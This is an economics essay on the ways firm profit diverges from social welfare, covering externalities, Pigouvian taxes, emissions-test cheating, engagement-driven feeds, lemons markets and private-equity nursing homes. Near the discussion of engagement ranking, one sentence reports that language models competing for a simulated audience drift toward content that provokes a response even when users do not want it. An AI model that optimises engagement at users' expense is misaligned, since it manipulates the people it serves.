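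Jones and Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the average return on innovation for the whole economy, so what one firm gains by imitating another or taking its customers cancels out. In their basic calculation, an economy spends 2.7 percent of a year's output on research, which permanently raises its output by 1.8 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that gain is worth 36 percent of a year's output, about 13 times the cost. The ratio is lower if investment in new machinery or learning on the job deserves some of the credit, but they still find benefits of many times the cost under conservative assumptions. ITIF (2020), a think tank in Washington, reports a range of $4 to $20 in social benefits per dollar from research of this kind. These are averages, and the next dollar of research could return much less.

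A. Michael Spence showed in 1976 that firms may also choose the wrong products. A firm that charges every customer the same price may receive only part of a product's value, and the share varies from one product to another. Suppose a bakery can add one new kind of loaf, and either kind would cost $5 a loaf to bake. Three hundred people would pay $8 each for a seeded loaf. For a gluten-free loaf, 30 people would pay $30 each and another 90 would pay $12. The most profitable price for the seeded loaf is $8, which earns the bakery $900 and leaves buyers with no surplus. The most profitable price for the gluten-free loaf is $12, which earns $840 and leaves the 30 people who would have paid $30 with a surplus of $540. The bakery chooses the seeded loaf, although the gluten-free loaf would create $1,380 in value after baking costs, compared with $900 for the seeded one. In general, profit-seeking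 firms are biased against products that a few people value very highly.

If the bakery could charge each person the most they would pay, it would choose the gluten-free loaf and earn the full $1,380. Its profit would then accurately measure the loaf's value, and its customers would gain nothing from it.

A new firm can also earn more than it adds to total surplus, by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose the town's bakeries keep the price at $8 and sell 4,000 loaves a day. A newcomer opens, charges the same price and takes 500 of those sales. Its loaves cost $5.75 each to bake, so it earns $1,125 a day before rent. Rent now matters, because a bakery that has not yet opened can still avoid it, and after paying $600 the newcomer is $525 ahead. The old bakeries no longer bake their 500 most expensive loaves, which also cost $5.75 on average, so they lose $1,125. The town buys the same amount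 of bread at the same price, and total surplus falls by the $600 spent on another shop.

N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston analyzed this effect, known as business stealing, in 1986. They found that free entry brings in too many firms when firms sell identical goods above marginal cost and each newcomer reduces the others' sales. When the goods differ, a newcomer also adds variety but cannot charge for the variety's full value, so there may be too many firms or too few. At the competitive price of $7, business stealing would do almost no harm, because rivals would have earned almost nothing on the sales they lost.

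### Friedman against Hart and Zingales

In a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, Milton Friedman argued against having managers pursue aims broader than profit, which these gaps might seem to justify. He wrote that a manager works for a company's owners and should do what they want, which is usually to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. If the manager spends company money on a social cause, owners get lower returns, customers pay higher prices or employees earn lower wages. In effect the manager is taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. Owners who care about the cause can give to it themselves.

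Friedman's argument is about who should decide, and it could be right even if profit were a bad measure of a firm's contribution. But he limits it to firms that compete openly and without deception, which excludes some cases where profit and welfare diverge. He does not exclude pollution, because he thinks a manager should spend no more on reducing it than the law requires or the company's own interest justifies.

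Michael Jensen and Jean Tirole later argued, as Fleurbaey and Ponthière recount, that a manager who answers to everyone can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who benefits from it. Requiring the manager to maximize profit at current prices partly solves this problem, because it replaces a vague duty to everyone with a calculation that others can check. To check it, they would still need to know the firm's costs, which the firm knows best.

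In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that managers should serve the owners, but that this does not mean maximizing profit, because owners also care about things other than money. Friedman's division of labor, in which the company earns and the owners give, works when the owners can do good as cheaply as the company can, as with donations to a museum. It often fails for harm that the company itself causes, because preventing the harm can be much cheaper than repairing it. Their example is a retailer that sells high-capacity ammunition magazines. Owners worried about mass shootings may achieve more by having the company stop selling the magazines than by donating the profits to a gun control campaign.

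Suppose a bakery can earn $100 more by dumping its ash in a stream, and its owners would together pay up to $200 to keep the stream clean. If cleaning the stream costs $60, Friedman's advice to maximize profit works. The bakery dumps the ash, the owners pay for the cleaning, and they end up $40 ahead. If cleaning costs $300, the owners would not pay for it. They would gain $100 but lose a clean stream worth $200 to them, so maximizing profit would leave them worse off by their own standards.

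Hart and Zingales seem right about such cases. Their conclusion is stronger because it requires managers to serve only the owners, but that also limits it. Managers count a harm only as far as the owners care about it, and a neighbor who drinks from the stream but owns no shares has no say. Friedman would leave the neighbor's protection to the law, which is a good answer where the law already makes the bakery pay for the damage. Where it does not, the bakery's profit is greater than its contribution, and the neighbor can rely only on the owners' consciences for protection.

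Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on company policy, but they see a problem with takeovers. Suppose a buyer plans to dump the bakery's ash in the stream and offers slightly more for its shares than they are worth if the stream stays clean. A small shareholder knows her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she sells. If the others do the same, the stream is polluted even though most of them would have voted to protect it. Fleurbaey and Ponthière find a similar problem in product markets. Unless customers or suppliers care how a firm behaves, firms that maximize profit tend to drive out those that maximize joint value, even though total surplus would be larger without the profit-maximizers.

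## Externalities and unpriced goods

When ash from a bakery fills a stream, a neighbor who drinks from it loses something he values, but no price changes. The bakery's profit depends only on prices and on the quantities it buys and sells, so the neighbor's loss doesn't affect it. The same is true of an evening spent on a free website. The user may value her time highly, but the company doesn't pay her for it.

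Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, traced such cases to missing markets. Suppose Carol and Dan live next to a bakery's chimney. Arrow's method treats the smoke at each person's window as a separate good, which the bakery produces along with its bread. If Carol could charge the bakery $1.20 for the smoke from each loaf and Dan could charge 80 cents, smoke would add $2 to the cost of a loaf. Every effect would then have a price, and the first welfare theorem would hold for the longer list of goods. On this account, the inefficiency comes from the missing market for smoke, not from the fact that one person's actions affect another.

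To price every externality, an economy with n people and m ordinary goods would need n²m prices by Arrow's count, because each person's use of each good may matter to everyone. A town of 1,000 people with 100 ordinary goods would need 100 million prices.

Most of these markets could not work anyway. A seller of clean air has to be able to withhold it from people who don't pay, but nobody can clean the air at Carol's window and leave it dirty at Dan's. Even where withholding is possible, each of the new goods has exactly one buyer and one seller, so neither is a price-taker. Arrow's example is a lighthouse that never has more than one ship in range and whose keeper knows when each ship will arrive. The keeper can turn off the light for a ship that hasn't paid, but he and the ship's owner still have to haggle, because neither has a competitor whose offers would settle the price. If haggling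 is expensive, it may be most efficient to provide the light for free.

It is harder to say which effects should count as externalities. Someone who hates the thought of other people taking drugs in private is worse off, by his own preferences, when they do. Arrow wondered whether the idea of an externality has to cover everything a person cares about, or whether a society could refuse to count some preferences, as John Stuart Mill might have wished. He left the question open. It doesn't arise for smoke and ash, which physically harm people.

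### Smoke in the bread market

Suppose the smoke from the town's ovens does $2 of harm to neighbors for every loaf. Nobody charges the bakeries for it, so competition still leads to 5,000 loaves a day at $7 each. In thousands of dollars a day:

| Loaves (thousands) | Surplus of buyers and bakeries | Harm to neighbors | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
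| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Raising output from 4,000 to 5,000 loaves adds $1,000 to the surplus of buyers and bakeries but does $2,000 of additional harm. Total surplus is highest at 4,000 loaves, where the last loaf is worth $8 to its buyer, costs $6 to bake and does $2 of harm.

Profit and the welfare of bread buyers can still rise together. Suppose a dirtier fuel cuts the cost of a loaf by $1 but doubles the harm from smoke to $4 a loaf. Once every bakery uses it, output rises to 5,500 loaves a day and the price falls to $6.50. Profit and consumer surplus each rise from $12,500 to $15,125 a day. But the daily harm to neighbors rises from $10,000 to $22,000, so total surplus falls from $15,000 to $8,250.

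Competition makes it hard for a single bakery to refuse the fuel. If the town has a hundred equal bakeries and one keeps using the cleaner fuel, it earns about $101 a day while each of its rivals earns about $151. If rent is $120 a day, the clean bakery closes.

### Taxes and bargains

The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments tax activities that harm bystanders. With the original fuel, a tax of $2 a loaf makes each bakery count the harm as a cost. Buyers pay $8, the bakeries keep $6, and output falls to 4,000 loaves. Consumer surplus and profit each drop from $12,500 to $8,000 a day. The tax raises $8,000, which equals the remaining harm, and total surplus reaches $16,000.

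Economists usually advise the government to spend the $8,000 on something other than payments to the neighbors. Such payments would fully compensate them, but people who expect compensation have less reason to avoid living next to an oven.

To set the tax correctly, a government has to know how large the harm is. If it charges $4 a loaf when the harm is $2, output falls to 3,000 loaves and total surplus is $15,000, the same as with no tax. Any tax between zero and $4 raises total surplus above its no-tax level, so a rough estimate can still help.

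The choice of what to tax also matters. Suppose a filter that costs 50 cents a loaf would remove all the smoke. A tax on bread gives bakeries no reason to install it, because they would owe $2 a loaf either way. A tax on smoke would lead every bakery to buy the filter. Output would be 4,750 loaves, the smoke would harm nobody, and total surplus would be about $22,600, compared with $16,000 under the bread tax. However, a tax on smoke requires someone to measure the smoke, and the bakeries would benefit from a low reading.

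Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved could sometimes solve the problem themselves. Suppose one of the hundred bakeries bakes 50 loaves a day and sells them at $7 each. If it baked only 30, it would lose $20 in profit, because the last 20 loaves earn it $1 each on average, but its neighbors would avoid $40 of harm. They could pay the bakery $30 to cut back, and each side would be $10 better off.

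Now suppose the neighbors have a legal right to clean air. The bakery has to pay them at least $2 for each loaf it bakes, which is worthwhile only for the 30 loaves that are cheapest to bake. Output is the same as when the neighbors paid the bakery. If all hundred bakeries made such bargains, the price of bread would rise to $8 and each bakery would bake 40 loaves, as under Pigou's tax.

Coase knew that this depends on low transaction costs, and said that they often aren't low. If 400 neighbors share the $40 of harm, each loses 10 cents, which is less than the time spent attending a meeting is worth. Each would also benefit from the bargain even without contributing to it. If instead the bakery needs permission from all 400, any one of them can hold out for most of the gain. Arrow describes the same problem for developers who need to buy many small plots, since each owner can demand the project's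 entire net benefit. Governments use compulsory purchase to avoid this problem.

Bargaining can fail even when it costs nothing. In an example from Arrow, each of three people can produce one unit alone, any two can produce four together, and all three can produce five. An agreement to split the five units is stable only if every pair gets at least four, since a pair could otherwise do better by leaving. Each person belongs to two of the three pairs, so this would take at least six units, and no split of five is stable. Arrow's example is about joint production, but a bargain over smoke among several bakeries and neighbors can be unstable for the same reason.

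### What pollution costs

Real economies have many industries like the smoky bakeries. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimated the damage each American industry did through air pollution in 2002. The researchers used a model that follows six pollutants from about 10,000 sources to the people, crops, forests and buildings they reach. For each source and pollutant, they added one ton to actual emissions and recalculated the damage across the whole country. They then multiplied the resulting 60,000 prices per ton by the tons each source emitted.

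The total came to $184 billion a year, with electricity and other utilities responsible for a third. They compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other industries. Value added includes wages and rent as well as profit. In seven industries, the damage was larger:

| Industry | Damage as a multiple of value added |
|---|---|
| Solid waste combustion | 6.7 |
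| Oil-fired power plants | 5.1 |
| Sewage treatment | 4.7 |
| Coal-fired power plants | 2.2 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.9 |
| Marinas | 1.5 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.4 |

Coal-fired power plants did $53 billion of damage, more than the next three industries together. Early deaths accounted for 94 percent of it. The damage came to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, when American households paid an average of 8.4 cents. These figures leave out carbon dioxide, which would add $15 billion in the central estimate.

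The estimates depend heavily on the value placed on an early death. Muller and colleagues used $6 million for a working adult of average age and less for older people, because they have fewer years left. Coal's ratio falls from 2.2 to 0.8 if the figure is $2 million, and rises to 5.6 if the $6 million applies at every age. The ranking of industries hardly changes, so the study is better evidence of which industries do the most damage relative to their size than of exactly how much damage they do.

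The country may still be better off with these industries, because value added leaves out consumer surplus. In the bread market, suppose that the harm is $4 a loaf, that baking still costs what it did originally, and that the bakeries buy everything they use from other industries. Their value added is then just their profit, $12,500 a day, which is less than the $20,000 of harm. But consumer surplus is another $12,500, so the town is $5,000 a day better off with bread than without it. It would do better still by baking only 3,000 loaves. Muller and colleagues also note that fees may understate what a sewage plant is worth to the people it serves.

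Their explanation for coal is that the plants polluted too much and sold electricity too cheaply. The plants already needed tradable permits to emit sulfur dioxide, which caused most of the damage. But there were so many permits that, at most plants, a permit to emit a ton of the gas cost less than the damage from that ton. A price on pollution that is much lower than the harm therefore corrects only part of the problem.

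American air has become much cleaner since the middle of the last century. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* (Muller 2019) estimates that air pollution damage fell from around 30 percent of output after the Second World War to less than 10 percent in 2016. Output grew faster than output minus pollution damage before Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and more slowly afterwards, so after 1970 the usual statistics understated how much the economy was improving. Stanford University's *How much does air pollution cost us* reports damage of $790 billion in 2014, or about 5 percent of output, after a fall of 20 percent in six years. That figure is much higher than the $184 billion for 2002 even though air quality improved, so the difference must come mainly from methods and coverage.

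*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), a working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, applies the same accounting to data centers. It estimates that generating electricity for about 2,800 of them did $25 billion of damage in 2025, mostly through greenhouse gases, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion depending on the assumptions. The central estimate is about 5 percent of what the data processing and hosting industry adds to national output, but in North Dakota the damage was more than five times the industry's output there.

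Muller suggests that companies choose where to build data centers partly for cheap electricity, which often comes from plants whose damage isn't in the price. In Iowa, for example, a megawatt-hour cost businesses an average of $110 and did an estimated $152 of damage. Assuming that AI accounts for 15 percent of the electricity data centers use, he attributes $3.7 billion of their damage to AI, which he finds small beside the likely gains in productivity. Even if he is right, many data centers could be in the wrong places, because a large total gain doesn't show that companies are avoiding the damage they could cheaply avoid.

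### Customers who want a false result

A tax or limit on pollution works only if someone measures the pollution honestly. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars emit too much, and drivers can choose any licensed garage. Drivers want their cars to pass, and garages want them to come back for repairs and servicing, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Garages therefore have an incentive to pass cars that should fail, at the expense of people who breathe the exhaust but have no part in the transaction.

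In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, increased leniency. New garages, which had few regular customers and a high risk of going out of business, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

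Drivers in crowded markets might have had cleaner cars, so the study used a change in the testing rules to separate that explanation from cheating. Since 2004, New York has tested cars from the 1996 model year onwards by reading their onboard computers. Older cars still had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can defeat by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and differences in how clean the cars were would not readily explain that. The evidence of cheating is strong, although the study did not randomly assign competitors to garages.

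Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a similar sign of cheating when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles that the stricter standards should have put at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed.

The garages in New York could not compete on price in the usual way because the price was restricted. They competed instead on quality as customers saw it, and customers preferred a false pass to an honest failure. Competition therefore led garages to serve their customers better in a way that harmed the public. Something similar can happen among manufacturers. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models in which fiercer competition between carmakers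 leads to more cheating.

### Services that users don't pay for

Many online services are free to users because advertisers pay for them. The price that guides the company is then what advertisers will pay for a user's attention, which can be very different from what the service is worth to the user. Suppose a news app can run one of two feeds, and advertisers pay it one cent for each minute that someone reads. For each reader, each day:

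| Feed | Minutes of reading | Value to the reader | Advertising revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reports | 20 | 50 cents | 20 cents | 70 cents |
| Arguments | 30 | 20 cents | 30 cents | 50 cents |

The company runs the feed of arguments. If it dropped advertising and could charge readers what each feed was worth to them, it would run the local reports instead. Readers still use the feed of arguments because 20 cents of value is better than none. The company will see in its figures that they spend more time on it than they would on the local reports.

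A rival could offer the local reports and win over every reader who compared the two. This threat constrains advertising-funded companies, but less so when people want to use the service their friends use, or when what they do in the moment differs from what they would choose on reflection.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with real payments to measure how much college students' valuations of TikTok and Instagram depend on whether other students use them. If everyone else stayed on, the average user wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks and $47 to deactivate Instagram. If the other participants at their university deactivated too, the average user would have paid $28 to be without TikTok and $10 to be without Instagram.

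These answers are consistent. The average TikTok user values being on the app with everyone else $59 more than being the only one off it, but $28 less than a campus without it. Being the only one off the app is therefore $87 worse for that user than a campus without it. The usual measure of consumer surplus would count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok, although TikTok itself creates the disadvantage that users are paying to avoid. Luxury brands can work the same way if people buy them partly to avoid looking poor.

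The version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025 also finds that welfare is positive by the standard measure and negative once the measure includes the effect on people who don't use the platform. The students may not be typical of other users, and four weeks without an app may be more attractive than a lifetime without it. But the experiment shows that people can willingly use a product that they would prefer not to exist. No single user can escape this problem by switching, and a company that measures its success by the number of users has no reason to notice it.

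Personal data can create a similar trap. Suppose Ann and Ben each value the privacy of their shopping habits at $1, and a bakery would pay up to 50 cents for each person's data, so neither should sell. But their habits are so similar that the bakery can work out most of either person's from the other's. If each expects the other to sell, each has perhaps 10 cents' worth of privacy left to protect, and will sell it for 20 cents. Together they lose $2 of privacy and receive 40 cents. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that such markets can lead people to share far more data than is efficient, at prices far too low.

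For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media and similar apps over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than that of people who were never offered the money, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

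Another randomly chosen group received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, but no payment for using their phones less. They used the tool and spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the apps over twelve weeks, a fall of 16 percent. People who always did what they thought best would have no use for such limits. The researchers combined these results with a model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That estimate, unlike the measured fall of 22 minutes, depends on the model being right. A company funded by advertising earns the same from a minute that a user regrets as from one she values.

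In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement reflects what people want from a feed. In early 2023 they collected posts that Twitter's ranking system had chosen for several hundred users, along with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. The system chose posts it predicted people would click on, share or reply to. Of the political posts it chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users said the chosen posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the system's political posts to those in the chronological feed.

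But the same users slightly preferred the system's choices overall. Engagement predicted what they wanted fairly well for most posts but poorly for political ones, because people reply to political posts that make them angry. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed had less anger and hostility but also fewer posts from the other political side, which may have made it worse in that respect. Companies that train a system to maximize engagement can expect a similar pull toward content that gets a response, even when users don't want it. Researchers have also seen this when language models compete for a simulated audience.

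Free services can still be valuable to their users. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked large samples of Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answers in 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and people may exaggerate when no money is at stake. But even if the true values are a tenth as large, users get a lot of value for free. Search engines also don't make life worse for people who don't use them, so the objection that applies to TikTok is weaker for the search and maps figures.

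Another experiment shows that one service can benefit people greatly by one measure and harm them by another. Before the American elections of 2018, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The median user had asked for about $100. Those who left gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news, and reported being slightly happier. Afterwards they wanted somewhat less money to stay away, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss the site.

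A free service can be very valuable to its users even if some changes to it harm them, so the evidence of high value is consistent with the evidence of harm. A free map service can be worth thousands of dollars a year to someone, and advertising can be the cheapest way to fund it. The company may still change the map in a way that raises advertising revenue but makes the map worse, and users will stay as long as they keep some of their surplus.

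### Missing insurance and futures markets

Some markets are missing because, as Arrow points out, people can't make a contract that depends on an event unless both sides will know whether it happened. For example, a life insurer may be unable to tell which customers will probably live long. If it charges everyone the same rate, the healthier customers buy less cover, the insurer pays out more than it planned, and the rate goes up. Arrow notes that the result is inefficient and not obviously better than compulsory insurance.

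Markets for future delivery are also rare. A manufacturer might like to buy steel for delivery in five years, but it doesn't know whether it will have customers, what its competitors will sell or what kind of steel it will need. It would buy if it could insure against those risks. Because no market offers that insurance, the manufacturer bids less than any steelmaker will accept, and no market for future steel forms.

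Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when insurance is missing, a government may be able to help people by changing prices. The gains and losses from a small price change cancel, as they did for the ten extra loaves, only if a dollar counts the same for buyers and sellers. With complete insurance markets, people who expected to be short of money in bad years would insure against them until they valued an extra dollar in a bad year, relative to one in a good year, the same as everyone else did. Without insurance, a price change can move money from people who need it less to people who need it more.

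Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and the town buys 5,000 loaves a day at $7 in both. In a bad year, many townspeople lose work and a dollar is worth twice as much to them as in a good year. To the bakeries' owners, a dollar is worth the same in either. Now suppose the government gets the bakeries to bake 100 more loaves a day in bad years and 150 fewer in good years:

| Year | Change in price | Buyers | Bakeries |
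|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −10 cents | +$505 a day | −$515 a day |
| Good | +15 cents | −$739 a day | +$716 a day |

Over one bad day and one good one, the bakeries gain $201. The buyers lose $234 in cash overall, but the $505 they gain comes when they need it most, so it is worth $1,010 to them in good-year dollars and they come out $271 ahead. Both sides gain from a policy that moves output away from the point where price equals marginal cost. A small move loses very little value, since the last loaf was worth only about what it cost to bake, and the change in price partly substitutes for the missing insurance.

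If the townspeople could insure themselves directly with the bakeries, they would already have made this trade and the policy would add nothing. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, some tax or subsidy would almost always improve the outcome. To find it, a government would have to know how much a dollar is worth to different people in different years. An insurer with the same knowledge could often have offered them the insurance.

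## Hidden quality and persuasion

A bakery that uses bad flour harms its own customers, whereas smoke from its oven harms people who had no part in the sale. The customers agreed to buy the bread, but they would have refused or paid less if they had known what was in it. Whether the bakery can profit from bad flour therefore depends on what customers can tell about the bread when they pay.

### A cheaper loaf

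Suppose the bakeries can switch to a poorer flour that saves them $1 a loaf but makes each loaf worth $3 less to the buyer. If buyers can see the difference, a bakery that switches has to charge $4 while its rivals charge $7. It saves $1 but gives up $3 in price, so it earns $2 less on every loaf and has no reason to switch.

If buyers can't see the difference, they keep paying for the loaf they think they are getting, and every bakery gains by switching. Marginal cost falls to 1 + Q while demand stays at 12 − Q, so the market settles where

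12 − Q = 1 + Q, so 2Q = 11, Q = 5.5 and P = 6.5.

Marginal cost now climbs from 1 to 6.5, which makes profit ½ × 5.5 × (6.5 − 1) = 15.125. Buyers believe that their surplus is ½ × 5.5 × (12 − 6.5) = 15.125 as well. But each of the 5.5 thousand loaves is worth $3 less than they believe, so their true surplus is

15.125 − 3 × 5.5 = 15.125 − 16.5 = −1.375.

The townspeople would be better off if the bakeries closed. The most eager buyers still gain up to $2.50 a loaf, but buyers who would have paid less than $9.50 for a good loaf lose. Sales, revenue and profit have risen and the price has fallen, so a baker who looked only at the accounts would think the bakery was serving the town better than before.

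Buyers may eventually work out that the bakeries can get away with poor flour, and assume that they use it. Demand then falls to 9 − Q, and the bakeries do worse than they did with good flour. In thousands of loaves and thousands of dollars a day:

| Flour | Loaves | Price | Profit | True consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | $7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Poor, and buyers don't know | 5.5 | $6.50 | 15.125 | −1.375 | 13.75 |
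| Poor, and buyers expect it | 4 | $5 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

No single bakery can improve on the outcome in the last row by going back to good flour. Its customers wouldn't notice the difference, so it would spend $1 more on each loaf and still sell it for $5. It can, however, look for another cut in quality that buyers don't yet expect.

### The market for lemons

Suspicion can also destroy a market. George Akerlof showed this with the example of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") have to sell at the same price. In his model, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold.

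Suppose the cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range. At a price of $2,000 every owner would sell. The average car would then be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would pay $2,000. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them, and the average gets worse:

| Price | Share of cars for sale | Average value to owners | Average value to buyers |
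|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | 75% | $750 | $1,125 |
| $1,125 | 56% | $563 | $844 |
| $844 | 42% | $422 | $633 |

At any price, the cars for sale are worth only three-quarters of that price to buyers. So no cars are sold, and the $500 gain that the average sale would have produced is lost.

This happens only if owners know more about their cars than buyers do. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value any car at the average of $1,000 and buyers would value it at $1,500, so every car could sell at a price in between. There must also be a supply of very bad cars. If an inspector kept every car worth less than $700 off the market, the rest would be worth an average of $1,350 to their owners and $2,025 to buyers, so buyers would pay $2,000 and even the owner of the best car would accept.

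Akerlof chose numbers that made the market collapse completely, but real used-car markets exist. More often, some of the better goods disappear and the rest still sell. He thought health insurance for older Americans, before the government provided it, was a serious case, with healthier customers dropping out as they do in life insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. He also argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the honest trade it prevents.

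### Prices that buyers overlook

Buyers in Akerlof's model are never fooled, because they know how good the average car is and refuse to overpay. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* studies a market in which some buyers don't think about part of the price. One of its examples is the printer, whose ink can cost ten times as much as the machine over its life. In one survey, only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

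Their main example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think about extras when they book end up spending $20 on things like parking and room service. For simplicity, they assume these extras cost the hotel nothing. If all guests are like this, competition pushes the price of the room down to $80, and the hotel breaks even.

A rival could advertise what guests really pay at this hotel and offer a room for $100 with free extras. But a guest who understands the advertisement can do better by booking the $80 room and avoiding the extras, for example by taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. If avoiding them is $10 worth of trouble, the stay costs her the equivalent of $90 instead of $100. The rival has taught another hotel's guests how to save money without winning any of them over. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it applies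 even when advertising is free.

When a hotel has both careless and careful guests, the careless ones subsidize the careful ones. Suppose 60 percent overlook the extras. The hotel then charges $88 for the room, since it collects an average of $12 per guest from extras. Careless guests pay $108, while careful guests pay $88 and go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras. That trouble is wasted, because the extras cost nothing to provide.

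In this example, hotels can keep hiding the price of extras when more than half of guests overlook it. If only 40 percent of guests were careless, charging $20 for extras would bring in an average of $8 per guest, but charging $10 would bring in $10, because careful guests would buy them too. Hotels would then have no reason to hide the price. The room would cost $90, everyone would pay $100 in total, and nobody would waste any effort.

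The hotels earn the same profit in either case, because competition returns the money from the extras to guests through cheaper rooms. Profit therefore doesn't show whether careless guests are overpaying. A hotel can rely on its customers' mistakes even if it faces strong competition and earns ordinary profits.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers learn to avoid add-on fees, paying fewer of them the longer they have been with a bank. They still expect hidden charges to survive, because new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees.

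### Private equity and nursing homes

A patient leaving the hospital for a nursing home may be frail or confused, and has little chance to learn from experience. She usually doesn't pay most of the bill either. In the United States, government programs provide about 75 percent of the average home's revenue, at daily rates that don't depend on the quality of care, so a home can cut quality without lowering its price.

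Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened when private equity funds bought such homes. These funds buy companies largely with borrowed money and typically sell them after three to seven years, and the fund managers keep about a fifth of the gain. The comparison homes were also run for profit, so the study measures the effect of strengthening the profit motive rather than introducing it.

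The data covered 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, who had short stays in nursing homes between 2005 and 2016. Private equity funds bought 1,674 homes in the sample. About one patient in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. The researchers compared homes before and after a purchase with other homes in the same period and found that the death rate at purchased homes rose by 0.3 percentage points.

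However, the homes admitted healthier patients after the funds bought them, which could hide worse care. To correct for this, the researchers used patients' distance from the homes, because someone who lives closer to a private equity home than to another home is more likely to go there, whether or not she is especially ill. They estimated that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent. Applied to every stay in such homes over twelve years, that comes to about 22,500 additional deaths.

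Changes in staffing are a plausible cause. Nursing assistants, who wash patients and help them move, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient-day. The homes employed more registered nurses, whose work is more medical, and deaths rose proportionally less among high-risk patients than among others. The homes' official quality ratings fell, but earlier research had found that such ratings have little effect on where patients go.

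The homes' reported net income didn't change. Interest payments more than tripled, and rent and fees to the new owners also rose, so the funds could still make money from the purchases. The profit motive therefore wouldn't have shown up in the homes' own accounts.

Most of the estimated harm depends on the distance method, since the simpler comparison gives an effect about a seventh as large. The method assumes that living near a private equity home affects survival only by making a patient more likely to go there. Patients who lived nearer and farther away were similar in age and health, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, though a further analysis suggested a similar average effect among other patients, with small benefits for some. The funds didn't buy homes at random, but death rates at the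 homes they bought showed no sign of rising before the purchase.

Other studies found less evidence of harm. Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method on long-stay residents in Ohio and found little evidence that quality fell, but they didn't study deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. In studies of the Covid-19 pandemic, private equity homes did as well as others or better. Gupta and colleagues kept the 11 percent estimate in the version they published in 2024. The evidence that some patients died because of these purchases is fairly strong, but the figure of 22,500 is much less certain.

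### Warranties and reputation

Sellers often have good reasons to show buyers the quality of their goods. A bakery that promised $3 to anyone who found poor flour in a loaf would gain nothing by using poor flour, and customers who knew that could safely pay $7. Akerlof lists guarantees first among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, since they move the risk of a defect from the buyer to the seller.

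A warranty works only if the buyer can show afterwards that something was wrong. Someone who can't detect poor flour by eating it can't claim the $3. A warranty is of little use to a nursing home patient who dies, since her family may never know whether better care would have saved her. Warranties can also make customers careless, because the seller pays for damage that customers could have prevented.

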